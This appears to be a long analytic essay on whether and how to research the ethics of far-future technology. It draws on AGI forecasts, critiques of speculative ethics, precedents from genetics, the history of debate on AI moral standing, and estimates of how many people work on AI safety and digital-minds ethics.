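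A much larger panel expects a longer wait, though for a more demanding kind of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May. It defines artificial general intelligence as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

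| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, one forecaster | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | AI advances as fast as is technically feasible |
| Median expert on the panel | Artificial general intelligence | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that it exists |
| Median superforecaster on the panel | Artificial general intelligence | 50% by 2047 | The same |

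The experts' dates assume a condition that has an 80 per cent chance of being met. Multiplying their probabilities by that chance gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, so their overall even-odds date is later than 2050. This conversion is only rough because medians do not combine exactly. The panel may also be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, four times out of five, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that could do this for tasks of 3.1 hours.

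Averages also hide a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts was between experts, and the other half was each expert's own uncertainty. Even if experts agreed on the date, they could still disagree about what would happen next. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of eight AI forecasters and ten people with outstanding forecasting records, starts from a dispute over whether automating AI research would transform the economy or have a much milder effect. Trammell's logarithm is one reason the effect might be milder.

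In the earlier example, the break-even chance of arrival within about ten years was 31 per cent. The panel's 20 per cent by 2039 falls below that and favours waiting, but the AI Futures Project's 80 per cent by 2035 favours starting now. An automated coder would not by itself create a digital mind or settle an asteroid, so the higher figure overstates how soon many of the ethical questions will become practical. The lower figure may understate how soon they will, because a digital mind could deserve moral concern without outperforming professionals at anything.

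### What holds on either timetable

Some research can wait whether technological progress is slow or fast. If progress is slow, later generations will understand atomically precise manufacturing much better than we do. If it is fast, the technology will probably come late in the period of rapid progress, when AI can help. Detailed plans for dividing up other galaxies can also wait, unlike an agreement that nobody may send settlers there without wide consent.

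Other questions are already practical. Companies decide what their AI systems should refuse to do, governments set norms for autonomous weapons, and diplomats discuss the use of space. A philosopher who wants to influence these decisions has to do the work before they are made, even if artificial general intelligence is fifty years away. On both views, course setting and training are also worth doing early, because people with broad skills can move to whichever problem turns out to matter.

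Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible is only partly right. A temporary rule on asteroid mining is useful if progress is slow and at least gives people more time if it is fast. But an agreement to share power after a race for superintelligence is worthless if the winner can reverse it. The parties would have to make it binding while they still knew little about the world it would govern, which could be a serious mistake if progress turned out to be slow.

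Digital minds are the hardest case, because here the right amount of work depends on the forecast. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that unnecessary preparation usually wastes little, and compare it with home insurance, which nobody can buy once a fire has started. One low-budget plan would be to keep a small group of researchers on the subject and expand it when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. But it takes years to train a philosopher who also understands computing and law, and on the AI Futures Project's timetable that signal might come only months before people needed the answers. The small group would therefore have to be good enough to do most of the work itself. On the panel's timetable, the group could spend a decade or two preparing and still not have seen the signal. Their salaries would have been spent, and they would have given up other research.

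## Can ethics say anything reliable about technology that does not exist?

Researchers who spent twenty years preparing for digital minds would have used the time well only if their conclusions fitted the minds that eventually arrived, and nobody can check that in advance. Some of their conclusions would hold even if nobody ever copied a mind, such as the conditional claim that if people can copy a mind at will, one vote per copy will favour whoever copies fastest. But a recommendation that Parliament change the voting laws within ten years depends on several predictions. Critics accuse ethicists of arguing for the conditional claim and then behaving as if they had shown that the law must change.

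### How an "if" becomes a "then"

The best-known version of this accusation concerns nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* pointed out that bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, when medicine was ancient and biotechnology had been advancing for decades. The founders of "nanoethics" started when much of their subject did not exist yet. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann diagnosed many of them with an "if and then" syndrome. Their arguments started with a technology that might be possible, then treated it as if it were certain, and concluded that its consequences needed attention now.

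Nordmann's clearest example is about immortality. If doctors could stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann accepts this, but he thinks it is easily shortened to the claim that anyone who now doubts that research will defeat ageing is complicit in murder. Unlike the original, the shortened version obliges everybody to support the research today, however remote its success.

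He found a similar slide in the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Paralysed patients could spell out words by concentrating, at 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. The minutes suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, they might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. But two data points fit almost any curve. If the speed had kept rising by the same amount each year, patients in 2020 would have managed about 22 letters a minute. If it had kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would have managed about 180,000, more than two hundred times as fast as anyone talks.

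In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned paralysed patients' attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, 40 to 50 per cent of conversational speed. The forecast was badly reasoned, but it was off by years rather than centuries. Nordmann was still right to insist that no trend led from spelling devices to machines that read thoughts, since the implants pick up signals for moving the mouth and tongue.

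His main practical complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, and people shouldn't waste it on implausible futures. He contrasts these debates with the one about climate change, in which nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water. Politicians and the public first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to stop it.

Nordmann also thinks we have no sound basis for judging a distant future. He argues that we can't appeal to a fixed human nature, because people have changed throughout history, or to today's standards, because the question presupposes that today's conditions have gone. We could tell future people what is good for them, which is paternalistic, or give up judging. He would rather ask why we should accept the promises that scientists and their funders are making now. This is good advice about promises, but it helps less with decisions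 that may become locked in. People who refuse to judge the future of the solar system may still determine it by letting the first company to arrive keep what it finds.

A further argument applies mainly to human enhancement. Nordmann doubts that anyone can say what a better humanity would be. He asks whether we would be better off if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King, or whether a crowd of Gandhis would start beating one another up. He says we have no vantage point from which to answer, so enthusiasts break the person down into functions and ask for more of each, as engineers do with a product. He may be right, but we don't need a picture of an improved human species to ask whether it is wrong to delete a digital mind.

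Nordmann objects to presenting strange invented cases as foresight, not to inventing them. Asking whether you would choose your present body and mind if you could choose any, for example, is a good way to learn about yourself, even if you don't believe anyone will offer you the choice. He also thought ethicists were neglecting technology that already worked, such as electrodes implanted deep in the brain, which could relieve tremors and depression at the flick of a switch and raised the prospect of people being controlled remotely.

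Nordmann's criticism of bad arguments holds up well, but his sense of which futures were incredible holds up less well. He attacked a 2006 passage in which Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption that could well turn out to be false". Nordmann read this as inferring a serious possibility from ignorance, and compared it to a creationist's demand for equal treatment. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert now puts the chance of human-level AI by 2050 at roughly 40 per cent, so Bostrom's sentence looks cautious. If everyone in 2007 had taken Nordmann's advice about what deserved attention, they would have dropped AI, among other subjects.

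### Whether likelihood is the right filter

In a reply published in 2008, the Oxford philosopher Rebecca Roache called speculation a red herring. She argued that ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not current or most likely. An unlikely outcome can be worth preparing for if it would be bad enough, and a ban on speculative scenarios would rule out some of the most important projects in ethics and leave science without guidance. In *The ethics of doing human enhancement ethics*, Rueda (2023) takes up her point that some pressing issues may matter less than future ones. Advanced cancer a year from now is more worrying than a headache today because it is so much worse.

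Roache seems right about the principle, but applying it requires probabilities, and the "if and then" habit distorts them. Suppose an hour spent on a problem that certainly exists prevents 10 units of harm, while an hour spent on a future scenario prevents 1,000 units if the scenario comes about. If the chance of that is 2 per cent, studying the scenario has an expected value of 20 units and is the better choice. But if the true chance is 0.2 per cent, and people said 2 because they had heard the story so often, the expected value is only 2 units and they should have spent the hour on the present problem. Roache and Nordmann therefore disagree less than it appears, because Roache says what ethicists should maximise and Nordmann describes one way they misjudge the probabilities.

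Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, takes a middle position. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided that those who use it make clear what kind of knowledge claims they are relying on. But he refuses to call it applied ethics and instead calls it "explorative philosophy", which draws on anthropology, the interpretation of meaning and the theory of knowledge. On this view, a paper about uploading a brain may teach us a lot about what we take a person to be, but a minister drafting a bill has no reason to consult it.

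An example from Rueda's paper shows what Grunwald means. In 2012 the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson imagined a "God Machine" that, in 2050, monitors everyone's thoughts and alters them within nanoseconds when someone is about to do something grossly immoral. They wanted to show that losing the freedom to do terrible things matters little when the benefits are large. Whether their argument succeeds does not depend on whether anyone could build the machine. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* borrows a list of six forms of speculative reasoning, including the counterexample, the argument by analogy and the thought experiment that prompts an intuition. Most of the six need no forecast either.

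The problem with Grunwald's boundary is that subjects cross it. In the 1960s an essay on whether a computer could be wronged was plainly explorative, but by 2025 a company was making decisions about that question. Somebody had to notice the change, and the people best able to do so were those who had studied the question while it was still explorative.

### Questions at three levels

Anticipatory ethics tries to make the step from "if" to "then" more disciplined. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey 2012) starts from the problem that nobody knows which devices a line of research will produce or how people will use them. An ethicist can study only the features that almost any version of the technology will have. For instance, it was clear before engineers had designed most nuclear power stations that every design would leave radioactive waste. Brey prefers the alternative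 of relying on forecasts of particular devices, which lets the ethicist consider many more issues but with a greater risk of being wrong.

In a companion paper on information technology, Brey (2012) divides the analysis into three levels, each with its own kind of ethical question: the technology itself, the artefacts engineers make with it, and the applications people find for them. A good example is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain in enough detail to run a computer model that thought and behaved as the original did.

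| Level | What the ethicist studies | A question about brain emulation | What could make the question irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Features that nearly every version would share | May researchers run the emulated brain of an animal that might suffer? | Nobody ever gets an emulation to work |
| Artefact | Devices and procedures that engineers might develop | If scanning destroys the brain, may a healthy person volunteer? | Engineers find a way to scan a living brain without harming it |
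| Application | Uses in a particular setting | May a law firm run a hundred copies of its best lawyer and delete them on Friday? | Ordinary AI does the legal work more cheaply |

Each level adds assumptions. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone emulates a mammal's brain this century, a 70 per cent chance that scanning is destructive if they do, and a 20 per cent chance, given both, that firms want copies of their staff. The three questions then have a 10, 7 and 1.4 per cent chance of becoming practical. These figures are invented, but the question about the law firm, which is the most vivid of the three, is the least likely to arise as stated whatever the figures.

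The question about animals would also come up earliest. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. Researchers working towards human emulation will probably emulate flies, mice and monkeys first, and many of the early emulations will be faulty. In a 2014 paper, Sandberg proposed that researchers should assume that an emulation has whatever mental properties the original animal had, and treat it accordingly. Experimenters could already follow that rule. Human emulation may be a long way off. Sandberg recalls that a 2007 workshop at the Future of Humanity Institute led to a technical roadmap the following year, and that by a second workshop in 2023 many of the visions of 2007 had become "practical reality". He helped write the roadmap, so he isn't a neutral judge, and nobody has yet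 emulated a mouse.

Brey's levels help an ethicist decide where to look, but other methods differ on what to look for. An early one, ethical technology assessment, uses a checklist of nine issues such as privacy and sustainability. Brey criticizes it for leaving out autonomy, dignity and informed consent. In another method, researchers write scenarios in which technology and morality change together. They might suppose that people who grew up with an emulated grandmother would find our worries about emulation quaint. They are right to consider such changes, since it makes no sense to assume that morality will stay fixed while technology changes. But Brey points out that predicting how an argument will end doesn't establish who is right. Scenario writers will also miss wrongs that the public never notices, such as those hidden inside a complicated system.

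Bhalla et al. (2025) add that some earlier frameworks assess a technology at only one moment, and propose a model that combines forecasting with consultation. It is hard to show that a newer model is more accurate than an older one, because the forecasts can't be checked for decades.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* makes a more modest proposal, that ethicists stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures they can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. Within it, they should identify features of a system that make particular harms or benefits more likely and that designers could change, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. For example, an agent that operates a computer on someone's behalf will give some company influence over what that person buys, which is worth knowing however capable such agents turn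 out to be.

The essay lists four conditions under which this kind of work is most useful: the technology is advancing rapidly, discoveries could reach the public soon after researchers make them, outcomes vary greatly, and people can influence those outcomes beforehand. Brain emulation meets the condition of widely varying outcomes and perhaps none of the others. If AI systems could have moral standing, that topic meets all four, because a company can retrain a model or change its instructions within weeks. The essay leaves open whether radically transformative AI falls inside the horizon.

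The essay's evidence that anticipation works is the case of biased algorithms. Researchers warned early that machine-learning systems used for decisions about people would discriminate against minorities, and the harm has so far been smaller than their papers might have led readers to fear. The essay attributes this to the warnings. That may well be right, but the harm would also be smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. To tell which explanation is correct, we would have to compare these results with those of firms or countries that ignored the warnings.

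### Whether distant dangers crowd out present ones

Nordmann's claim about scarce attention is partly empirical. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich, tested a version of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk to humanity, described harms it was already causing, or emphasised its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various dangers.

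Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. With so many participants, a large distraction effect would almost certainly have shown up. Participants were already much more concerned about present harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the idea that one fear drives out another, at least over a few minutes. It is weaker evidence about attention, because people can worry about many things and still have time to act on only a few. The participants read a handful of headlines and answered straight away, whereas the public debate goes on for years and affects what editors print and what legislators put on their agendas. Nordmann was also writing about ethicists, whose working hours are limited, so time they spend on the rights of emulated lawyers is time taken from studying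 electrodes in the brain.

The evidence about professionals is thinner and suggests the opposite. Rueda cites a study that found enhancement had grown more than any other subject in bioethics and philosophy of medicine publications in recent decades. He also cites a colleague's observation that a search for "human enhancement" turns up far more work than one for "preventable disease ethics". Neither finding proves that enhancement drew researchers away from more urgent subjects. The people who write about enhancement might otherwise have written about free will, and those who work on preventable disease may not use that phrase. Still, millions of people die of preventable diseases every year, and the radical forms of enhancement have hardly come closer since 2007. If ethicists gave any distant subject too much attention, it was probably enhancement. Rueda defends the research on other grounds,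 but he agrees that authors should say whether they are exploring a concept or advising on policy.

### Two precedents from genetics

Biologists first joined DNA from different organisms in a test tube in 1972. Two years later, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The safeguards included sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and loosened them within a few years as experience suggested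 the risks were small.

The participants had no data on the harm they feared, so they were doing ethics under real uncertainty. But they had advantages that far-future work usually lacks. The technique existed, everyone could see which experiments came next, and the participants ran the laboratories. They also kept to a general question about the technology: whether altered organisms might escape and cause disease. The organisers deliberately left biological weapons and genetically altering human beings off the agenda. The Soviet Union had by then started a secret programme to make weapons with the new methods, and in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Senator Edward Kennedy complained at the time that scientists were making public policy in private.

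The conference therefore shows that experts can act early on a danger nobody has observed, and revise their rules when they learn more. It's less clear that they judged the danger correctly. No epidemic followed, but we would expect that whether the safeguards worked or were unnecessary.

The Human Genome Project instead set aside money to study the ethical, legal and social implications of its research. James Watson, who led the American effort at the National Institutes of Health, announced in 1988 that part of its budget would go to this work. The share began at 3 per cent and rose to 5, and in 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum. The Department of Energy, which ran the other part of the American project, set aside about 3 per cent. The ethics funding was the largest investment in bioethics up to that time, and it started a decade before anyone had a draft of the human genome.

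The money paid for studies of genetic testing, counselling, privacy and discrimination. The programme's researchers saw early that employers and insurers would want genetic information and could use it against healthy people. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which forbids health insurers and most employers from using the information this way. The act does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. The research helped to define the problem, but patients' groups and scientists lobbied for the law for more than a decade, and we can't say how much the research contributed to its passage.

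Critics thought the programme was too close to its funder. It could study the consequences of sequencing the genome but had little scope to ask whether the government should be sequencing it. Some joked that it guaranteed work for bioethicists. Others objected that it produced papers but no policy, because its advisory working group had no authority to make policy. The group dissolved in 1997.

The forecasts that succeeded were at what Brey calls the level of the technology. A person's DNA gives some information about her future health, and insurers charge more for higher risks, so genetic testing was going to cause a conflict whatever machines it used. Applications were harder to foresee. In 2018 Californian police identified a serial killer by comparing DNA from his crimes with profiles that distant relatives had uploaded to a genealogy website. This depended on cheap consumer DNA tests,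 which nobody sold in 1990, and on genealogy, a hobby that few people would have thought to regulate.

### Sixty years of work on the moral standing of AI

The moral standing of AI is a harder test, because for most of the debate's history the kind of AI being discussed did not exist even in a laboratory. In 1964 the philosopher Hilary Putnam discussed the civil rights of robots and suggested that we must decide, rather than discover, whether a robot is conscious. In 1981 the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig reviewed the legal categories that might fit an intelligent machine, including dangerous animals, slaves, children and agents. In 1992 the lawyer Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee and whether it could claim constitutional rights.

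Most of the early papers on the subject had few readers for many years, and their writers often didn't know of one another. The early transhumanists, who hoped to transform humanity through technology, and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who built a general ethics of information, neither cited each other nor used the existing legal research. Two philosophers in the same department at the University of Twente both developed accounts on which a machine's moral standing depends on its relationships, and neither mentioned the other's work. Researchers this isolated can repeat one another for decades without finding out which of their ideas are any good.

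Publications began to multiply around the turn of the century, well before AI systems could hold a conversation, so the growth cannot have been a response to machines that seemed conscious. Part of it followed the growth of academic publishing. The papers that attracted the most attention usually tied the subject to something else people cared about, such as legal liability or the effects on human users.

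In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him. The following year Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and a large group of philosophers and scientists published a way to examine such claims. They used leading scientific theories of consciousness to derive 14 properties that a conscious system would be expected to have, such as a "global workspace" through which specialised parts of the system share information. They judged no existing system a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these properties. Their method assumes that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever they run on, which many philosophers deny.

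*Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, published in late 2024 by Long, Jeff Sebo and others, argued that there was a realistic possibility of conscious or otherwise morally significant AI in the near future. It advised companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their systems and prepare policies. Kyle Fish, a co-author, had by then joined Anthropic to work on AI welfare. Anthropic announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, citing tests in which a model had avoided harmful tasks and shown what looked like distress. In November it promised to keep the parameters of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, and to interview models before retiring them. In January 2026 it published a document on Claude's intended character that treats the model's moral status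 as a serious and unresolved question.

Here a philosophical argument led unusually directly to a corporate decision, through one author's change of employer. The measures were also cheap. A firm can store a model's parameters for very little, and few customers will object to losing the ability to abuse a chatbot. We don't yet know whether any company would accept a large cost for the sake of its models.

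The early work did supply ideas that people now use. Philosophers had distinguished whether a machine can *do* wrong from whether anyone can wrong *it*, and companies need to consider both questions. In a 2014 chapter, Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that two beings with the same functions and the same experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also considered minds that run faster than ours or copy themselves at will. A promise to keep a retired model's parameters makes sense only to someone who has considered what would count as death for a being that can be restored from a file. Writers were discussing that question long before any such file existed.

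They were less successful at imagining what would arrive. Much of the literature pictured an individual robot with one body and a continuous life, which might one day demand its rights. The program that arrived instead holds millions of separate conversations, adopts whatever character its makers and users ask for, and learned to talk from an enormous quantity of human writing. It isn't obvious which part of this would matter morally. It could be the stored parameters, a single conversation, or the character that recurs across many conversations.

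The human writing also spoils what would once have been the most natural evidence. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain machine is conscious, and that a conscious machine would tell you it suffers 90 per cent of the time. If the machine had never met human language about feelings, a machine without consciousness might say so 1 per cent of the time. On hearing it, you should raise your estimate to

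0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 91 per cent.

But a program trained on millions of human complaints may produce one without feeling anything. If it would do so 85 per cent of the time, the same words raise your estimate only to about 10.5 per cent. Developers can also train a model to deny having feelings, so the absence of complaints is equally weak evidence. Interviewing a model before its developers retire it is therefore a courtesy, but of doubtful value as evidence. Much of the recent research instead examines the system's internal workings for signs that training on human text is less likely to produce in the absence of feeling.

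This mistake about what kind of machine would be built damaged proposed tests more than principles. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's claim that a being's material makes no difference to its moral status applies to a language model as well as to a robot. But a proposal to grant rights to any machine that asks for them no longer works, because a language model can produce that request by imitating human writing.

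Some people in the industry oppose this work altogether. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argued in August 2025 that research on AI welfare was premature and dangerous because it would encourage users to believe AI was conscious when there was no evidence that it was. He wants companies to design AI that doesn't appear to be a person. His argument is close to Nordmann's complaint that ethicists give credibility to the futures they discuss, and that complaint has some force when the company discussing a model's feelings also sells the model. But Suleyman's policy also rests on a view about which machines are conscious. If a model's distress is real, removing the signs of it would hide the distress without relieving it.

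Legislators have also begun to take positions on AI personhood. In 2024 Utah prohibited its courts and agencies from recognising an AI system as a legal person. The legislature could rely on four decades of legal scholarship about machines and personhood, but there was no agreed way to tell whether the ban would ever wrong anyone.

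## How many people work on it, and does a small number show that more are needed?

If more people had looked for a reliable way to tell whether a machine can suffer, we might have one by now, or the problem might be so hard that extra people would have made no difference. Those who call for more research on far-future technology often begin by showing how few researchers there are, and they usually assume something closer to the first possibility.

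### Dung beetles and human extinction

A bar chart in Bostrom's 2013 paper compares the number of academic papers on four topics in the Scopus database in August 2012. "Dung beetle", "Star Trek" and "zinc oxalate" each had more papers than "human extinction". The bars aren't labelled with numbers, but *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter critical of Bostrom's work in the book *Calamity Theory*, puts the counts at about 900 for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction.

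Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* objected that such comparisons were a pointless criticism of legitimate research. Dung beetle research is certainly legitimate. The beetles bury livestock droppings, and Australia began importing foreign species in the 1960s because flies were breeding in cattle dung that its native beetles could not cope with. Bostrom could make his case without showing that dung beetles get too many papers, but he needed to show that one more paper on extinction would do more good than one more on beetles, which a bar chart can't show.

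The chart measures how often academics use a phrase. A paper about a virus that could kill everyone counts toward the last bar only if its title, abstract or keywords contain the words "human extinction". Some papers that contain those words are about something else. Psychologists call the fading of a learned response "extinction", so a study of "human extinction learning" may be about people losing their fear of a mild electric shock. Bostrom conceded in a note that much academic work bears on individual risks, but said that work on existential risk or human extinction as such is rare. The chart is an even poorer measure of work on the ethics of far-future technology, since a paper on whether copied minds should vote need not mention extinction.

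*Endgame Philosophy* supports a similar objection with new searches. In March 2020 Scopus held 100 papers on "human extinction" and 2,103 on "dung beetles", but 7,166 on "genocide". In JSTOR, which mainly covers the humanities and social sciences, a search for "human extinction" returned 66,809 results. On this view, Bostrom's narrow search terms miss a huge body of research, and people who study existential risk ignore what others have learned about genocide.

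The JSTOR figure is probably misleading. It is higher than the figure for "genocide" (43,926) and half the figure for "extinction" alone, which would be very surprising for an exact phrase, so the search seems to have included documents that use the two words separately. The point about genocide is better, because historians and lawyers who study it know a lot about how a state persuades its citizens that some group doesn't matter, which is relevant to how a society might treat digital minds. But most of them don't write about future technology, so we can't simply add their papers to the total.

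Bostrom's contrast also held in the second search. The number of papers on human extinction had at least doubled in seven and a half years, but so had the number on dung beetles, which was still about twenty times as large.

### Papers sorted by what they cite

In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) used a method that depends less on a single phrase. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, and found 3,437 documents with "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, abstract or, where available, full text. They then used bibliographic coupling, which links documents that cite the same sources. A shared source counted for less the more often documents in the collection cited it, so two papers that both cited an obscure article were linked more strongly than two that both cited a famous book.

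Software sorted the linked documents into clusters, and the researchers read titles and abstracts to identify each cluster's topic. They discarded clusters on unrelated topics, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to a patient. Ten clusters remained, containing 1,105 documents. About two-thirds of the original hits were excluded, some because they were irrelevant and others because they shared too few sources with the rest.

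The number of documents published each year on global catastrophe as a whole rose from around 10 in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23 per cent a year. Scopus added papers on dung beetles at a similar rate between the two searches, roughly 160 a year. The comparison is loose, because the databases differ and Jehn and colleagues' yearly totals still include some irrelevant documents.

Little of this output concerns the moral questions raised by far-future technology. Artificial intelligence has the most papers, and climate change has nearly as many. The ethics of digital minds is one theme within the AI cluster, which the review illustrates with five documents. Space settlement shares a theme with duties to future generations.

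Jehn and colleagues say that they mapped the research that uses these two terms, which is much less than all the research relevant to the risks. Nuclear war, for example, has no cluster of its own, although scientists have studied it for about as long as climate change. People who study nuclear war have their own vocabulary and seldom need the newer terms. The same is true of most lawyers who have written about machines and personhood, so the review probably misses much of their work too.

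The review also shows how much the field depends on a few people. Small groups of authors wrote most of the documents in the clusters on foundational texts and food security. Authors in the United States and Britain contributed around 60 per cent of all publications, and about three-quarters of authors were men. The number of publications in the field fell in 2020, although academic publishing as a whole did not fall and papers on pandemics increased. Jehn and colleagues think researchers may have switched to COVID-19. In a large field, a few dozen people changing subject would hardly affect the total.

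### Counting staff

The number of papers is a poor guide to how many people work on a subject, because one philosopher may publish every three years and one laboratory every month. The most detailed attempt to count people dates from September 2025 and covers AI safety, the effort to prevent AI from causing serious harm. The estimate was about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research, such as methods for inspecting a model's internal workings, and 500 in non-technical work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. For 2022, the same analyst estimated 300 in technical research and 100 in non-technical work.

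He found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool. Then he looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed how many of its people worked on safety. Readers soon pointed out both overcounts and undercounts.

| Entry in the count | Correction | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Apart Research, listed twice with 10 and 40 FTEs | It is one organisation | Too high |
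| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, 25 FTEs | A member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant | Too high |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, 10 FTEs | A member of staff counted about 18 | Too low |
| Google DeepMind, 30 technical FTEs | A reader thought its safety team had more than 40 | Too low |
| Chinese research institutes | Several were missing | Too low |
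| University researchers outside safety organisations | The method could not find them | Too low |

A corrected version still came to about 600 and 500, but the growth it shows since 2022 is not fully reliable, because the analyst had found more organisations by 2025 and some of them had been working on safety for years. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true technical count was probably still 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200.

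Conference papers also suggest an undercount. A separate project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted by the three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to mid-2026, when one of that year's conferences had yet to take place. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3 to 8.3 per cent. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 had a detectable link to a known safety organisation or funder. Some links will have gone undetected, but most of these papers evidently come from people whom a list of safety organisations would miss.

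80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, estimated in January 2023 that about 400 people were working directly on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, with a 90 per cent interval of 200 to 1,000, plus perhaps 800 in complementary roles (*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*). Qureshi (2026), in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, raised the charity's figure to "a few thousand" people focused on the most important challenges from AI. A reply on Benjamin Todd's newsletter also gives a figure in the thousands rather than tens of thousands, even for the narrower problem of AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

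Growth alone can't explain the change from 400 to a few thousand. According to the 2025 count, the number of technical organisations was growing by 24 per cent a year. At that rate, 400 people would have become about 760 after three years. Most of the difference must come from a wider definition or from people the earlier estimate missed. A fair estimate is that 1,000 to 4,000 people work on the safety of advanced AI, but nobody knows the number to within a factor of two.

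### How few work on the ethical questions

Nearly all of these people are trying to make AI systems safe or to get governments to require safety. Hardly any are asking what a safe system should be used for, or what we might owe to it. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference project, the classifier put two under AI welfare. Machine-learning conferences are an unlikely place to find moral philosophy, but the staff count has a similar gap. Its 115 entries include neither Eleos AI Research nor New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, both of which study the moral standing of AI.

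80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* reported that, as of early 2024, perhaps only a few dozen people were working on the subject's most important questions. *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* also calls the field extremely neglected compared with AI safety, global health or animal welfare. Most of the field's effort has gone into whether AI could be conscious, and very few people study what governments should do while that remains unknown.

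No one has counted all the people who work on the ethics of far-future technology, so any total has to be added up from separate parts of the field. The figures below are guesses, in full-time equivalents (FTEs) for 2025, based on the sources where possible.

| Subject | Low | Middle | High | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral and political standing of digital minds | 30 | 60 | 150 | 80,000 Hours' "few dozen" in early 2024, with some growth |
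| How society should be organised after advanced AI, including lock-in | 15 | 30 | 60 | Forethought, the Center on Long-Term Risk and Formation Research, with 15 FTEs between them in the staff count |
| Which values AI systems should have | 5 | 20 | 60 | Small teams at companies and universities |
| Space settlement, enhancement and other technologies | 5 | 20 | 80 | Scattered academics, most of them part-time |
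| Total | 55 | 130 | 350 | |

The middle estimate is about one person for every eight or nine AI safety staff in the 2025 count. But the total depends heavily on whom we include. Researchers at Forethought also write about digital minds, so the first two rows may count some of them twice. The total would easily pass 350 if we counted every bioethicist who has written about human enhancement as a full worker, but twenty philosophers who each spend a fifth of their time on the subject add up to only four FTEs.

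Spending is even harder to measure. About $50 million went towards reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020, while companies spent billions making AI more capable. That year NASA spent roughly $150 million on finding asteroids and learning how to deflect them, although the chance of a large impact in any one century is tiny.

If "a few dozen" people meant 40 in 2024, and each cost an employer $150,000 including overheads, research on the ethics of digital minds cost about $6 million that year. America's National Human Genome Research Institute had a budget of roughly $660 million, and a rule Congress made in 1993 would reserve at least 5 per cent of it, or $33 million, for ethical, legal and social research. The ethics of genetics therefore received over five times as much from one agency as the ethics of digital minds probably received from all sources.

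### From "few" to "more"

None of these numbers shows by itself that more people should join. That conclusion also depends on a further premise, usually that each extra worker adds less than the one before.

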